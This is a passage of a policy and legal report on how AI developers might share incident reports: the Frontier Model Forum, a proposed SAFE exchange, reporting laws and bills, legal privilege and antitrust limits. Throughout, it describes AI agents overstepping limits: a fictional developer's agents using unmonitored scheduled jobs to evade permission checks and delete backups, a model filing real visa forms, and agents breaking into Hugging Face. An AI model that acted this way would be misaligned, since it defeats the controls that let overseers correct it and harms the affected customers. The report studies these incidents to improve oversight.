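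The Forum's record counts against a strong version of premise 2, that fear keeps developers silent, because fierce competitors have shared at least some safety information without a privilege like the one Congress gave hospitals. But the record doesn't show that a developer would tell its rivals about its own mistakes, because most of what the Forum describes is information that firms have little reason to hide. Jailbreaks are usually attacks by outsiders, and they affect every developer. Distillation costs developers money as well as creating risks, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it. Before the agreement, the Forum practised with even less sensitive material, by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing anyway.

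### Failures of a developer's own oversight

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer whose agents used unmonitored scheduled jobs to get past permission checks, belonged to the Forum. The fault might count as a "weakness" that compromises safety, or the agents' behaviour might count as a sign of autonomy. But the Forum's examples of weaknesses concern attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and Alder's case involved no attacker. A customer's lost backups are also much less serious than a threat to national security. An Alder engineer who wanted to share the fault and a lawyer who didn't could argue over whether the agreement covers it.

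The Forum may interpret its categories broadly. The "enhanced safety protocols" in its update could include better monitoring. But the published categories describe kinds of information and don't mention incidents or near misses, even though the Forum favours voluntary reporting of near misses in its brief on incident reporting.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind in 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had attacked the model or told it to use the real site. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly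 in October.

That month CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave such events a name, "super intelligence control incident", in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. In such an incident, an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby compromises the controls that limit its task or keep humans in charge. The term excludes events caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. A "control near miss" falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

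Alder's agents would meet this definition each time they evaded a permission check in a significant way, whether or not anyone lost data. The job that failed because a server was down was a near miss if judged by harm, but it would probably be a full incident under the federal definition because the agent had already escaped its controls. Two firms using different definitions could therefore categorize the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to combine. PSOs that each modified the Common Formats had the same problem.

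The guidance also sets up channels for developers to report control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. In both cases the reports go to the government, so Alder's rivals would learn about its monitor only if an agency warned them.

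AI developers often learn about each other's oversight failures at the same time as the public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that recent incidents became public through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached. Several places already have reporting laws, but those laws did not reliably bring these incidents to light. The voluntary disclosures show that fear doesn't always stop developers from disclosing failures. But they are a poor guide to what developers keep quiet about, because an agent that breaks into another company or files forms with the State Department leaves evidence with outsiders, while Alder's failed job left evidence only in Alder's logs.

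### SAFE, the proposed exchange

SAFE would cover Alder's fault much more clearly. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists agent misbehaviour among the events that organisations could report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft on August 4, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, and none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The alliance behind it had more than 120 members by then, according to SiliconANGLE.

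SAFE is meant to take reports from companies that use or host AI as well as those that develop it. This would matter for Alder's fault, since a customer may notice missing backups before Alder does. Incident reviews would examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring and the human operators. SAFE would then notify affected organisations, look for controls that fail repeatedly and publish advice. Where appropriate, it would also publish tests and detection rules that other firms could run on their own systems. A test that schedules a harmless job and checks whether the monitor detects it would be more useful to Alder's rivals than a general warning about monitoring.

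Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive gave three of the deadlines in the draft, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a critical commentary, listed five. Alder would face this timetable:

| Deadline | What Alder would do |
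|---|---|
| Immediately | Tell the customer whose backups its agent deleted |
| 72 hours | Notify any customers whose data it may credibly have exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings |
| 90 days | Report on its progress in fixing the fault |

The third step resembles a hospital's report to a PSO, but the fourth has no equivalent in the health-care scheme. Alder's sales staff would probably mind the public findings much more than the confidential report. The draft makes the 30-day publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". If Alder's customer threatened to sue, Alder's lawyers could cite the legal constraint to delay publication until the dispute ended.

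Deadlines also can't speed up reports of incidents a company hasn't noticed. Hoefer writes that another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. A four-day deadline that began at detection would not have shortened that delay.

SAFE's rules cover near misses, so on paper they require more than most incident-reporting laws. A company must also report an incident even if a person or agent caused it believing that a real system was a simulation. But these duties would apply only to organisations that joined, and a company that expected embarrassing incidents could stay out.

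The SAFE draft contains no promise that a report will be safe from courts or regulators. As TinyFish quotes it, the draft provides that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand in discovery the same prompts, commands and other records that a company preserves for SAFE, and it expects companies to act with that in mind.

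That is correct, though a plaintiff could already demand whatever logs a company kept. SAFE would increase a company's legal exposure because members would keep more records and write down what went wrong and why. Unlike the 2005 Act, SAFE would not protect that analysis, because a private alliance can't create a legal privilege.

Critics also disagree with the drafters about who would hold the reports. The Linux Foundation says SAFE should have independent governance and that no single vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. TinyFish counters that the proposal has no independent body to hold the data. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls reporting his own mistake to NASA, which he trusted because it was public, had no commercial stake and could not punish him. He finds no such institution in the SAFE draft,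 which admits governments only as "non-controlling observers".

Accascina also asks who would decide when a lesson is too dangerous to publish. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company could review. The Forum instead shares only with its members. That restriction makes sense for an unpatched jailbreak, because publishing it would help attackers. It makes less sense for Alder's fault once the main developers have fixed it, since many smaller companies may run agents with the same kind of monitor.

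Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised a problem that may be more serious. Pilots have a reason to report their mistakes because they get limited immunity and air traffic controllers can see the mistakes anyway. Outsiders often can't see an AI developer's mistakes until the developer discloses them, so SAFE would have little to offer in exchange for reporting them. Accascina agreed but replied that SAFE would at least give companies a common system of record.

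Flores also wrote, without giving a source, that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, OpenAI's disclosure prompted a rival to search for its own failures, which is how a channel like SAFE is supposed to work. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, so this is better evidence that sharing is useful than that it needs to be confidential.

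The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September 2026. The alliance doesn't appear to have adopted the draft or begun taking reports by early December.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed the outline of the third plan on September 15, 2026, when it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

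The details come from unnamed people who spoke to the press. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for cooperation on testing and audits. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) added that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration.

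*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, states that the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself.

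Reporting rules could greatly help a confidential channel if they gave every developer the same definitions and questions, as the Common Formats were meant to do for hospitals. But the press accounts don't establish who would receive the reports, whether rivals would see them, or what would happen to a developer that failed to report. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

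FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. A Standards Authority with similar powers could make developers report, which neither the Forum nor SAFE can do. But developers would then be confiding in a body that could punish them, which the rules on who may run a PSO largely prevent. The authority's founders could also separate the two roles by leaving the confidential exchange of near misses to the Forum and having the authority handle only serious incidents.

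李 reports that the new body's first evaluations would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, and the body would set that threshold. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who would have little part in writing its standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

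The memberships of these bodies match poorly. Meta belongs to the Forum but may not take part in the authority's first round. In September, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but xAI is outside the Forum. If Meta or xAI built its monitor the way Alder did, it might hear about the fault through one body and not another, or not at all.

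The founders don't appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern about risk.

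## What legal protection an AI incident report has

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can promise each other confidentiality, but their promises can't stop a court from ordering them to hand over a report. If Alder's customer sued over its deleted backups, the customer's lawyers could demand any relevant document, including a warning to Alder's rivals, even if the judge would not allow it as evidence at trial. Alder could ask the judge to limit who sees these documents, but the customer's lawyers would still see them.

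Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need those details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them to show what Alder knew and when.

### Legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit

Alder can withhold a relevant document only if a privilege or a similar rule covers it. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In a 1981 case about the drug company Upjohn, the US Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to questions from their company's lawyer. If Alder's lawyer asks the engineer for a memo on the scheduled jobs to help him advise the company, the memo is privileged but the facts in it are not, so the customer can still obtain the logs and question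 the engineer under oath about what she found. Alder can't protect an ordinary engineering discussion by copying a lawyer into it, because many courts ask whether legal advice was the main purpose.

The *work-product rule* protects documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is unrelated to the patient safety work product that hospitals send to PSOs. The protection is easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege. A judge can order a company to hand over factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and strategy get much stronger protection. The engineer's first search of the logs would probably fall outside the rule, because she was trying to find out what the agents were doing.

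The federal rules of evidence also give repairs some protection. The customer can't use the fact that Alder fixed its monitor to prove that the old monitor was negligent or defective. But most courts don't extend this protection to the investigation behind a repair, so the engineer's account of why the monitor needed fixing could still be used as evidence.

### Capital One's breach report

A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One shows how easily a company can lose work-product protection. In July 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had taken personal data on about 106 million people. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, for help with such incidents. Capital One hired a law firm, and both signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same kind of work on the same payment terms, except that the law firm would direct the work and receive the report. Customers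 soon sued and asked for the report.

Capital One argued that the report was work product. John Anderson, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia, ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and the district judge upheld his order the next month. The bank clearly expected lawsuits when Mandiant wrote the report, but it couldn't show that the report would have been much different without them. The earlier contract covered similar work, and the bank had first paid for it from a budget for business-critical expenses, not legal ones. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for ordinary business reasons.

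Alder would have a weaker case for protection than Capital One had. Advising rivals to check their scheduled jobs has an obvious safety purpose, and Alder would have written the report whether or not the customer sued. If Alder belonged to a channel and routinely filed such reports, its membership would resemble Capital One's standing contract with Mandiant.

The federal guidance on control incidents may make the argument even harder to make. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting and analysing evidence after an incident. According to Hoefer, developers should also analyse root causes and write after-action reports. A developer that adopts these practices will struggle to persuade a judge that it analysed an incident only because it feared a lawsuit.

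Companies can sometimes protect an analysis by running two investigations. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one team investigated for ordinary business purposes and another helped the company's lawyers. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota protected most of the second team's disputed documents. Alder could do the same, but this would protect its lawyers' analysis and not its engineers' analysis, which is the one rivals could use. Hospitals also keep two sets of records, but Congress protected the set that they share with other hospitals through a PSO.

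### When a rival receives a copy

A company that voluntarily gives a privileged communication to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege over it. If Alder sent its rivals the engineer's memo to the lawyer, the customer could then demand the memo from Alder. A confidentiality agreement between the companies would not normally prevent the waiver. The customer might also argue that Alder had waived privilege over other communications on the same subject.

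Work-product protection survives more kinds of sharing than attorney-client privilege does. A company generally loses it only by giving the document to an opponent in litigation, or by making it much easier for an opponent to get. Alder's rivals are not suing it, so a confidential exchange might leave the protection intact. But Alder would first have to show that it wrote the document because of a lawsuit, and sending it to rivals as a safety warning would suggest that it didn't.

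The *common-interest doctrine* lets separate parties with a common legal interest share privileged material without waiving the privilege. It doesn't protect documents that weren't already privileged, and a shared commercial interest is usually not enough. In 2016, New York's highest court limited the doctrine to communications about litigation that is under way or that the parties reasonably expect. The case concerned messages that Bank of America and the mortgage lender Countrywide had exchanged before their merger. Some other courts don't require pending or expected litigation.

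Alder and its rivals all want monitors that work, but that interest is mainly technical and commercial. If customers sued Alder and two rivals over the same monitor design, the three companies' lawyers could probably exchange privileged analysis for their joint defence. But by then the fault would already have harmed the rivals' customers, so the doctrine is a poor basis for warning companies before they share a legal problem.

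Companies have also asked courts to recognise a privilege for *self-critical analysis*, which would cover candid internal reviews whether or not a lawyer was involved. A federal judge protected a hospital's review of a patient's death on similar grounds in 1970, but federal appeals courts have mostly declined to adopt the privilege. In 1992 one refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. It reasoned that companies have many other incentives to review their safety and that fear of discovery seldom stops them.

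That reasoning counts against premise 3, on legal protection, because it implies that fear of discovery has little effect. But it was a judge's assumption about internal reviews, not a measurement. A company gets most of the benefit of reviewing its own safety, but much of the benefit of reporting to rivals goes to the rivals. So fear of a lawsuit could stop Alder from warning its rivals even if it would never stop Alder from investigating.

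### What current reporting laws protect

A developer that must report an incident to a government gets some confidentiality but hardly any protection in court. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the report's required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A developer can therefore comply with a short report that doesn't fully analyze the cause.

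SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't get one by asking the state. But the exemption does not apply to discovery, so a plaintiff's lawyer can ask for the developer's copy. The developer would have little chance of protecting that copy as work product, because it wrote the report to meet a legal duty. Courts in Kentucky and Florida rejected hospitals' claims of privilege over state-mandated reports for a similar reason.

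California can also share the reports with other state agencies and the federal government, and SB 53 doesn't stop regulators from using them against the developer. The risk is real, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Like that law, the Act does not appear to create a privilege. New York's general public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger people. Because the deadline is short, a developer may have to describe an incident before it understands the cause,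 and a plaintiff could later use an early mistake to suggest that the company misled the state.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Deadlines under the accompanying code of practice depend on severity, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The scope of the duty is less clear because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them.

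European authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but they can still act on what a report reveals. Plaintiffs in most EU countries have much weaker discovery rights than American plaintiffs do. A revised product-liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, will strengthen those rights somewhat. It covers software and lets judges order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. An American plaintiff could also ask a developer for the report it sent to European authorities.

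### Moran's bill

Congress has considered stronger protection. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days of learning about them, or face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

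The list of reportable events includes a model trying to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access, even if no one is harmed. If the bill covered Alder, the 40 times its agents evaded permission checks would probably qualify. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm, but they must have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. Alder's job that failed because the server was down might not qualify, because it threatened one customer's backups.

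In return, Moran's bill would give developers these protections:

- Nobody could obtain the report through a federal, state or local public-records request.
- Sending it to the government would not waive any existing privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Nobody could use it as evidence, or demand it in discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it.
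- Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it.

The last of these goes further than the 2015 cybersecurity law, which lets regulators use shared information to help write rules. Despite these protections, the government could use a report to respond to a threat to public safety or national security, or to check whether the developer had met its duty to report. A plaintiff could still establish liability with information from an independent source, such as Alder's logs or the engineer's testimony.

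The bill protects supporting documents only if the developer created them for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. Hospitals spent years in court over a similar test. Alder's engineer searched the logs to stop the agents from evading permission checks. The record of her search would therefore remain open to discovery, even if Alder copied all of it into the report. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to write the report separately and to keep engineers' written opinions out of other documents. Following that advice would protect Alder but make it harder for its staff to learn from the incident.

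The protection in court also applies only to cases against the developer that reported. Suppose a hospital uses Alder's agents and a patient sues the hospital over lost records. The bill's ban on discovery would not cover that case, so the patient might obtain the incident report from Alder. The hospital could then have a strong interest in blaming Alder, although it could not use the report itself in a case against the company.

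### Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, that would give NIST a year to set up a voluntary channel for companies, public bodies, civil-society groups and researchers to report AI incidents. A safety incident would be any event that materially increased the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. Alder could probably report both the deleted backups and the failed job.

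Public-records laws would not apply to the reports, and submitting one would not waive a privilege or trade-secret protection. The waiver provision is useful because most federal appeals courts have held that a company waives attorney-client privilege when it voluntarily gives a document to the government. But it only preserves a privilege the document already has. A report like Capital One's has none, and the incident section of Warner's bill doesn't restrict the use of such a report in court or by regulators, so Alder's customer could still demand Alder's copy.

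NIST would also create a public database of incidents, drawing on the confidential reports. Before publishing an account of a safety incident, it would have to consult the developer and conceal the identity of "those affected". It is unclear whether that phrase includes the developer. NIST would have to identify the causes of each incident, including the AI system involved. A developer could therefore volunteer a report and later find its product in the database, which would worry Alder's sales staff even if no customer sued.

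### The FRONTIER Act and the bills' prospects

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose broader federal oversight in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill. As introduced, it would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its threshold for some incidents is lower than California's, since it covers any loss of control of a frontier model, while California's equivalent category requires death or injury. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so Alder could dispute whether the term covers agents that escaped its monitor.

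Commerce officials could read the reports only if they had a specific need to. But state attorneys general could also choose to receive them, and the bill has no general ban on using the reports in court or in enforcement. It exempts independent assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests but does not expressly exempt incident reports. Officials would have to rely on the general exemptions to withhold incident reports, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

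The FRONTIER Act would also largely override state incident-reporting requirements for developers. A developer could then have to report more incidents to the federal government, without the explicit public-records exemption it now has under SB 53. Other developers might learn little from these reports, because the bill provides only for a yearly summary to Congress and the president, with the information anonymised and combined. The first summary would be due by January 2028, too late to help a rival that had the same fault as Alder.

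The table compares the laws and bills. Where it gives "yes" for a plaintiff, the developer could still object if another privilege applied.

| Law or bill | Deadline | Public-records protection | Could a plaintiff demand the developer's copy? | Could regulators use it against the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | At least partial | Yes | Yes |
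| EU AI Act | Depends on severity | Authorities must protect confidential information | Yes, in a US lawsuit | Yes |
| Moran's bill | 7 days | Exempt | No, in a case against that developer | Only to enforce the duty to report |
| Warner's bill | None; voluntary | Exempt, but NIST may publish an anonymised account | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | No express exemption | Yes | Yes |

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act as introduced on August 3, with no further progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The law firm King & Spalding judged in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that Warner's proposals were unlikely to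 pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Changes in liability law could matter as much as these bills. Steptoe also lists a Senate bill that would let people sue developers in federal court for harm from AI, which would make it riskier for a developer to write a candid report. It lists another that would give some developers immunity from civil lawsuits, which would remove much of the need for a privilege.

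### Reports that go only to rivals

Moran's bill and the incident section of Warner's protect information that a company gives to the government. If Alder warned its three rivals and nobody else, neither would protect the warning. If Alder reported to the Commerce Department under Moran's bill and sent its rivals a copy, the customer could argue that the copy was a separate document with a different purpose. The bill does not settle that argument. The 2005 health-care Act avoids this problem because permitted sharing does not waive its privilege.

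Warner's bill contains a narrow provision on exchanges between companies. It would create a pilot programme of at least three years in which the National Security Agency would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that supply the federal government. The agency could also authorise exchanges among those companies, and nobody could sue a participant for sharing information under the programme. But Alder's agents acted without foreign involvement. Even for a foreign threat, the provision would not stop the customer from suing over the original harm, and the programme's no-waiver clause covers only information that companies give to the government.

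The 2015 cybersecurity law has a similar limit. Even if it covered a warning about Alder's fault, it would not keep Alder's own records out of the customer's lawsuit.

Moran's bill would let Commerce use a report to prevent a threat to public safety or national security, which might include warning other developers. But the bill would not require a warning, and officials might reasonably decide that one customer's missing backups were not a threat on that scale.

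Alder could reduce its exposure by telling its rivals to check whether their monitors cover scheduled jobs, without mentioning the 40 incidents or the deleted backups. The customer might still use that message to show when Alder knew about the problem, but the customer would learn little about how the fault arose or how long it had lasted. One sentence may be enough for a competent engineer to find and fix a fault as simple as Alder's. Other faults take more explaining, and an intermediary can't recognise a pattern across companies without dates, commands and suspected causes. Those are the details a company's lawyers will be most reluctant to release without a privilege.

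## When antitrust law lets rivals exchange safety information

A privilege would keep Alder's report out of its customer's lawsuit, but Alder's lawyers also worried about antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. Competitors can generally exchange technical information about faults and attacks. The legal risk rises when a report also reveals a company's release plans or production costs.

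### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies. Alder can therefore decide alone to postpone a product or publish an account of its fault without breaking Section 1.

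Courts judge agreements by two standards, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. They condemn some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Competitors that fix prices or divide up customers can't defend themselves by arguing that their prices were fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also had a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have produced the same benefit.

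Safety does not excuse an agreement to stop competing. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because it depended on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. Alder's warning to its rivals doesn't depend on that assumption, because it helps by making each company's monitor work better, and the companies can go on competing over everything else.

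The penalties explain some of the lawyers' caution. A customer who proves an antitrust injury can recover three times the loss, and a court can make one defendant pay for the harm the whole group caused. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, although it generally reserves them for outright cartels.

### How courts judge an exchange of information

A plaintiff can use an exchange of information as evidence that competitors secretly agreed on prices or output. The exchange itself can also be an unlawful agreement if it weakened competition, even when nobody promised to charge a particular price.

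The Supreme Court condemned an exchange of that second kind in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, which together accounted for about 90% of box shipments from plants in the southeastern United States, told each other on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The boxes were much alike, and a seller that knew a rival's price usually matched it, though it remained free to charge less. The Court found that the exchanges had kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

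In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information among competitors are not illegal per se. Makers of plasterboard had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. The Court wrote that exchanging even price data can sometimes make a market more competitive, so judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It considered exchanges of current prices the most likely to harm competition.

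In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York set out more detailed questions. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged salary data, partly through a consultant, and an employee claimed that this held down pay. The trial judge dismissed her case. Judge Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, revived it after considering these points:

- whether the market's structure makes it easy for the companies to coordinate
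- whether the data are current or concern the future
- whether the data identify individual companies
- whether the public can also see the data
- whether the companies meet to discuss the data

A handful of companies make the leading AI models, so a court could find the market concentrated enough to be a concern, even though models differ from each other more than cardboard boxes do, which makes coordination harder. The legality of an exchange would then depend mostly on what the companies told each other.

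### Six things a developer might share

No court appears to have applied these tests to AI safety information, so the risks in this table are estimates based on the older cases.

| Item | What it reveals about competition | Antitrust risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Almost nothing; it is a technical flaw | Low | Let each company choose its own fix |
| An attacker's indicators | Nothing about the sender's products | Very low | Remove customers' details |
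| A root-cause analysis of failed monitoring | Some product design | Low to moderate | Remove customers, costs and future plans |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Little for a released model; a lot for an unreleased one | Low to high | Share methods, or wait until release |
| A planned release date | Future output | High | Leave it out |
| The cost of a safeguard | Current costs, and so perhaps prices | Moderate to high | Give only old averages from several companies |

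Alder's rivals would probably benefit most from the root-cause analysis, which describes a past failure and need not mention prices. Before sharing it, Alder should remove the customer's name, the contract terms and any reference to future products.

Developers compete partly on safety, so companies that pool all their safety work might stop trying to outdo each other. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using their joint work on pollution controls to hold the technology back by agreeing to install new devices only on dates that suited them all. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement restricted their exchanges of unpublished technical information about the devices. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) cites the case as an example of how courts have treated naked agreements to restrain innovation. Alder's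 exchange would be different as long as any member could fix a fault sooner or better than the others.

Test results are harder to classify. Alder would reveal little by sharing results for a released model, because rivals can test that model themselves. Results for an unreleased model show how good Alder's next product will be and suggest it is coming soon. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, which Felstead thinks may reflect a fear of scrutiny. Alder could explain how it runs a test without saying how its next model performed.

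A release date is information about future output. Suppose Alder tells its rivals that the monitoring fault will delay its next agent until June. The rivals could postpone their own improvements or keep their prices up until then, without agreeing to anything. If they agreed to wait for Alder, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output and condemn it per se.

Sharing the cost of a safeguard can weaken competition, even if the figure looks like a technical detail. If Alder tells its rivals that monitoring every scheduled job adds 4% to the cost of running an agent, they can better predict its prices. The companies might also decide together that such monitoring is too expensive to offer. An average of several companies' costs from the previous year would carry much less risk and still help a developer plan its budget.

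### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Companies used to have guidance on these questions from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Some of it defined *safety zones*, limits within which the agencies said they would not normally challenge an exchange.

The best-known safety zone came from a 1996 policy statement on health care, which companies in other industries also used as a guide. The zone covered surveys of prices and pay. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it, and readers could not be able to work out any one provider's figures.

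The Justice Department withdrew its health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC did the same that July. A Justice Department official argued that modern data analysis had made the old limits unreliable. The official said that companies could now extract useful information from data more than three months old, and that an exchange through an intermediary could harm competition as much as a direct one.

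In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines treated sharing information about prices, output, costs and strategy as riskier than sharing other information, and sharing future plans as riskier than sharing past events. According to Felstead, the agencies considered the guidelines outdated and partly based on policy statements that no longer applied. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies offered no replacement and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions, according to *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

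The guidelines would have given the leading AI developers limited assurance. Their general safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members almost certainly hold more. A separate safety zone for research required at least three comparable research efforts outside the group. The Forum might have met that test, depending on how many outside developers the agencies counted as comparable.

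On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should contain. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists information and data sharing among the subjects they wanted comments on. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticised the "abrupt withdrawal" of the old guidelines, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Comments were due by April 24, but the FTC (2026) extended the deadline to May 21.

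Several submissions asked specifically for help with AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote to request guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted more certainty for joint safety testing and standards, and for some kinds of information sharing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed restoring the 20% zone and adding another for sharing cyber-threat intelligence.

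The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs many AI start-ups, proposed a safe harbor for sharing information about the misuse of AI, but wrote that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans "should remain highly suspect". The safe harbor would cover sharing details of a jailbreak but not a release date, much as the court cases suggest.

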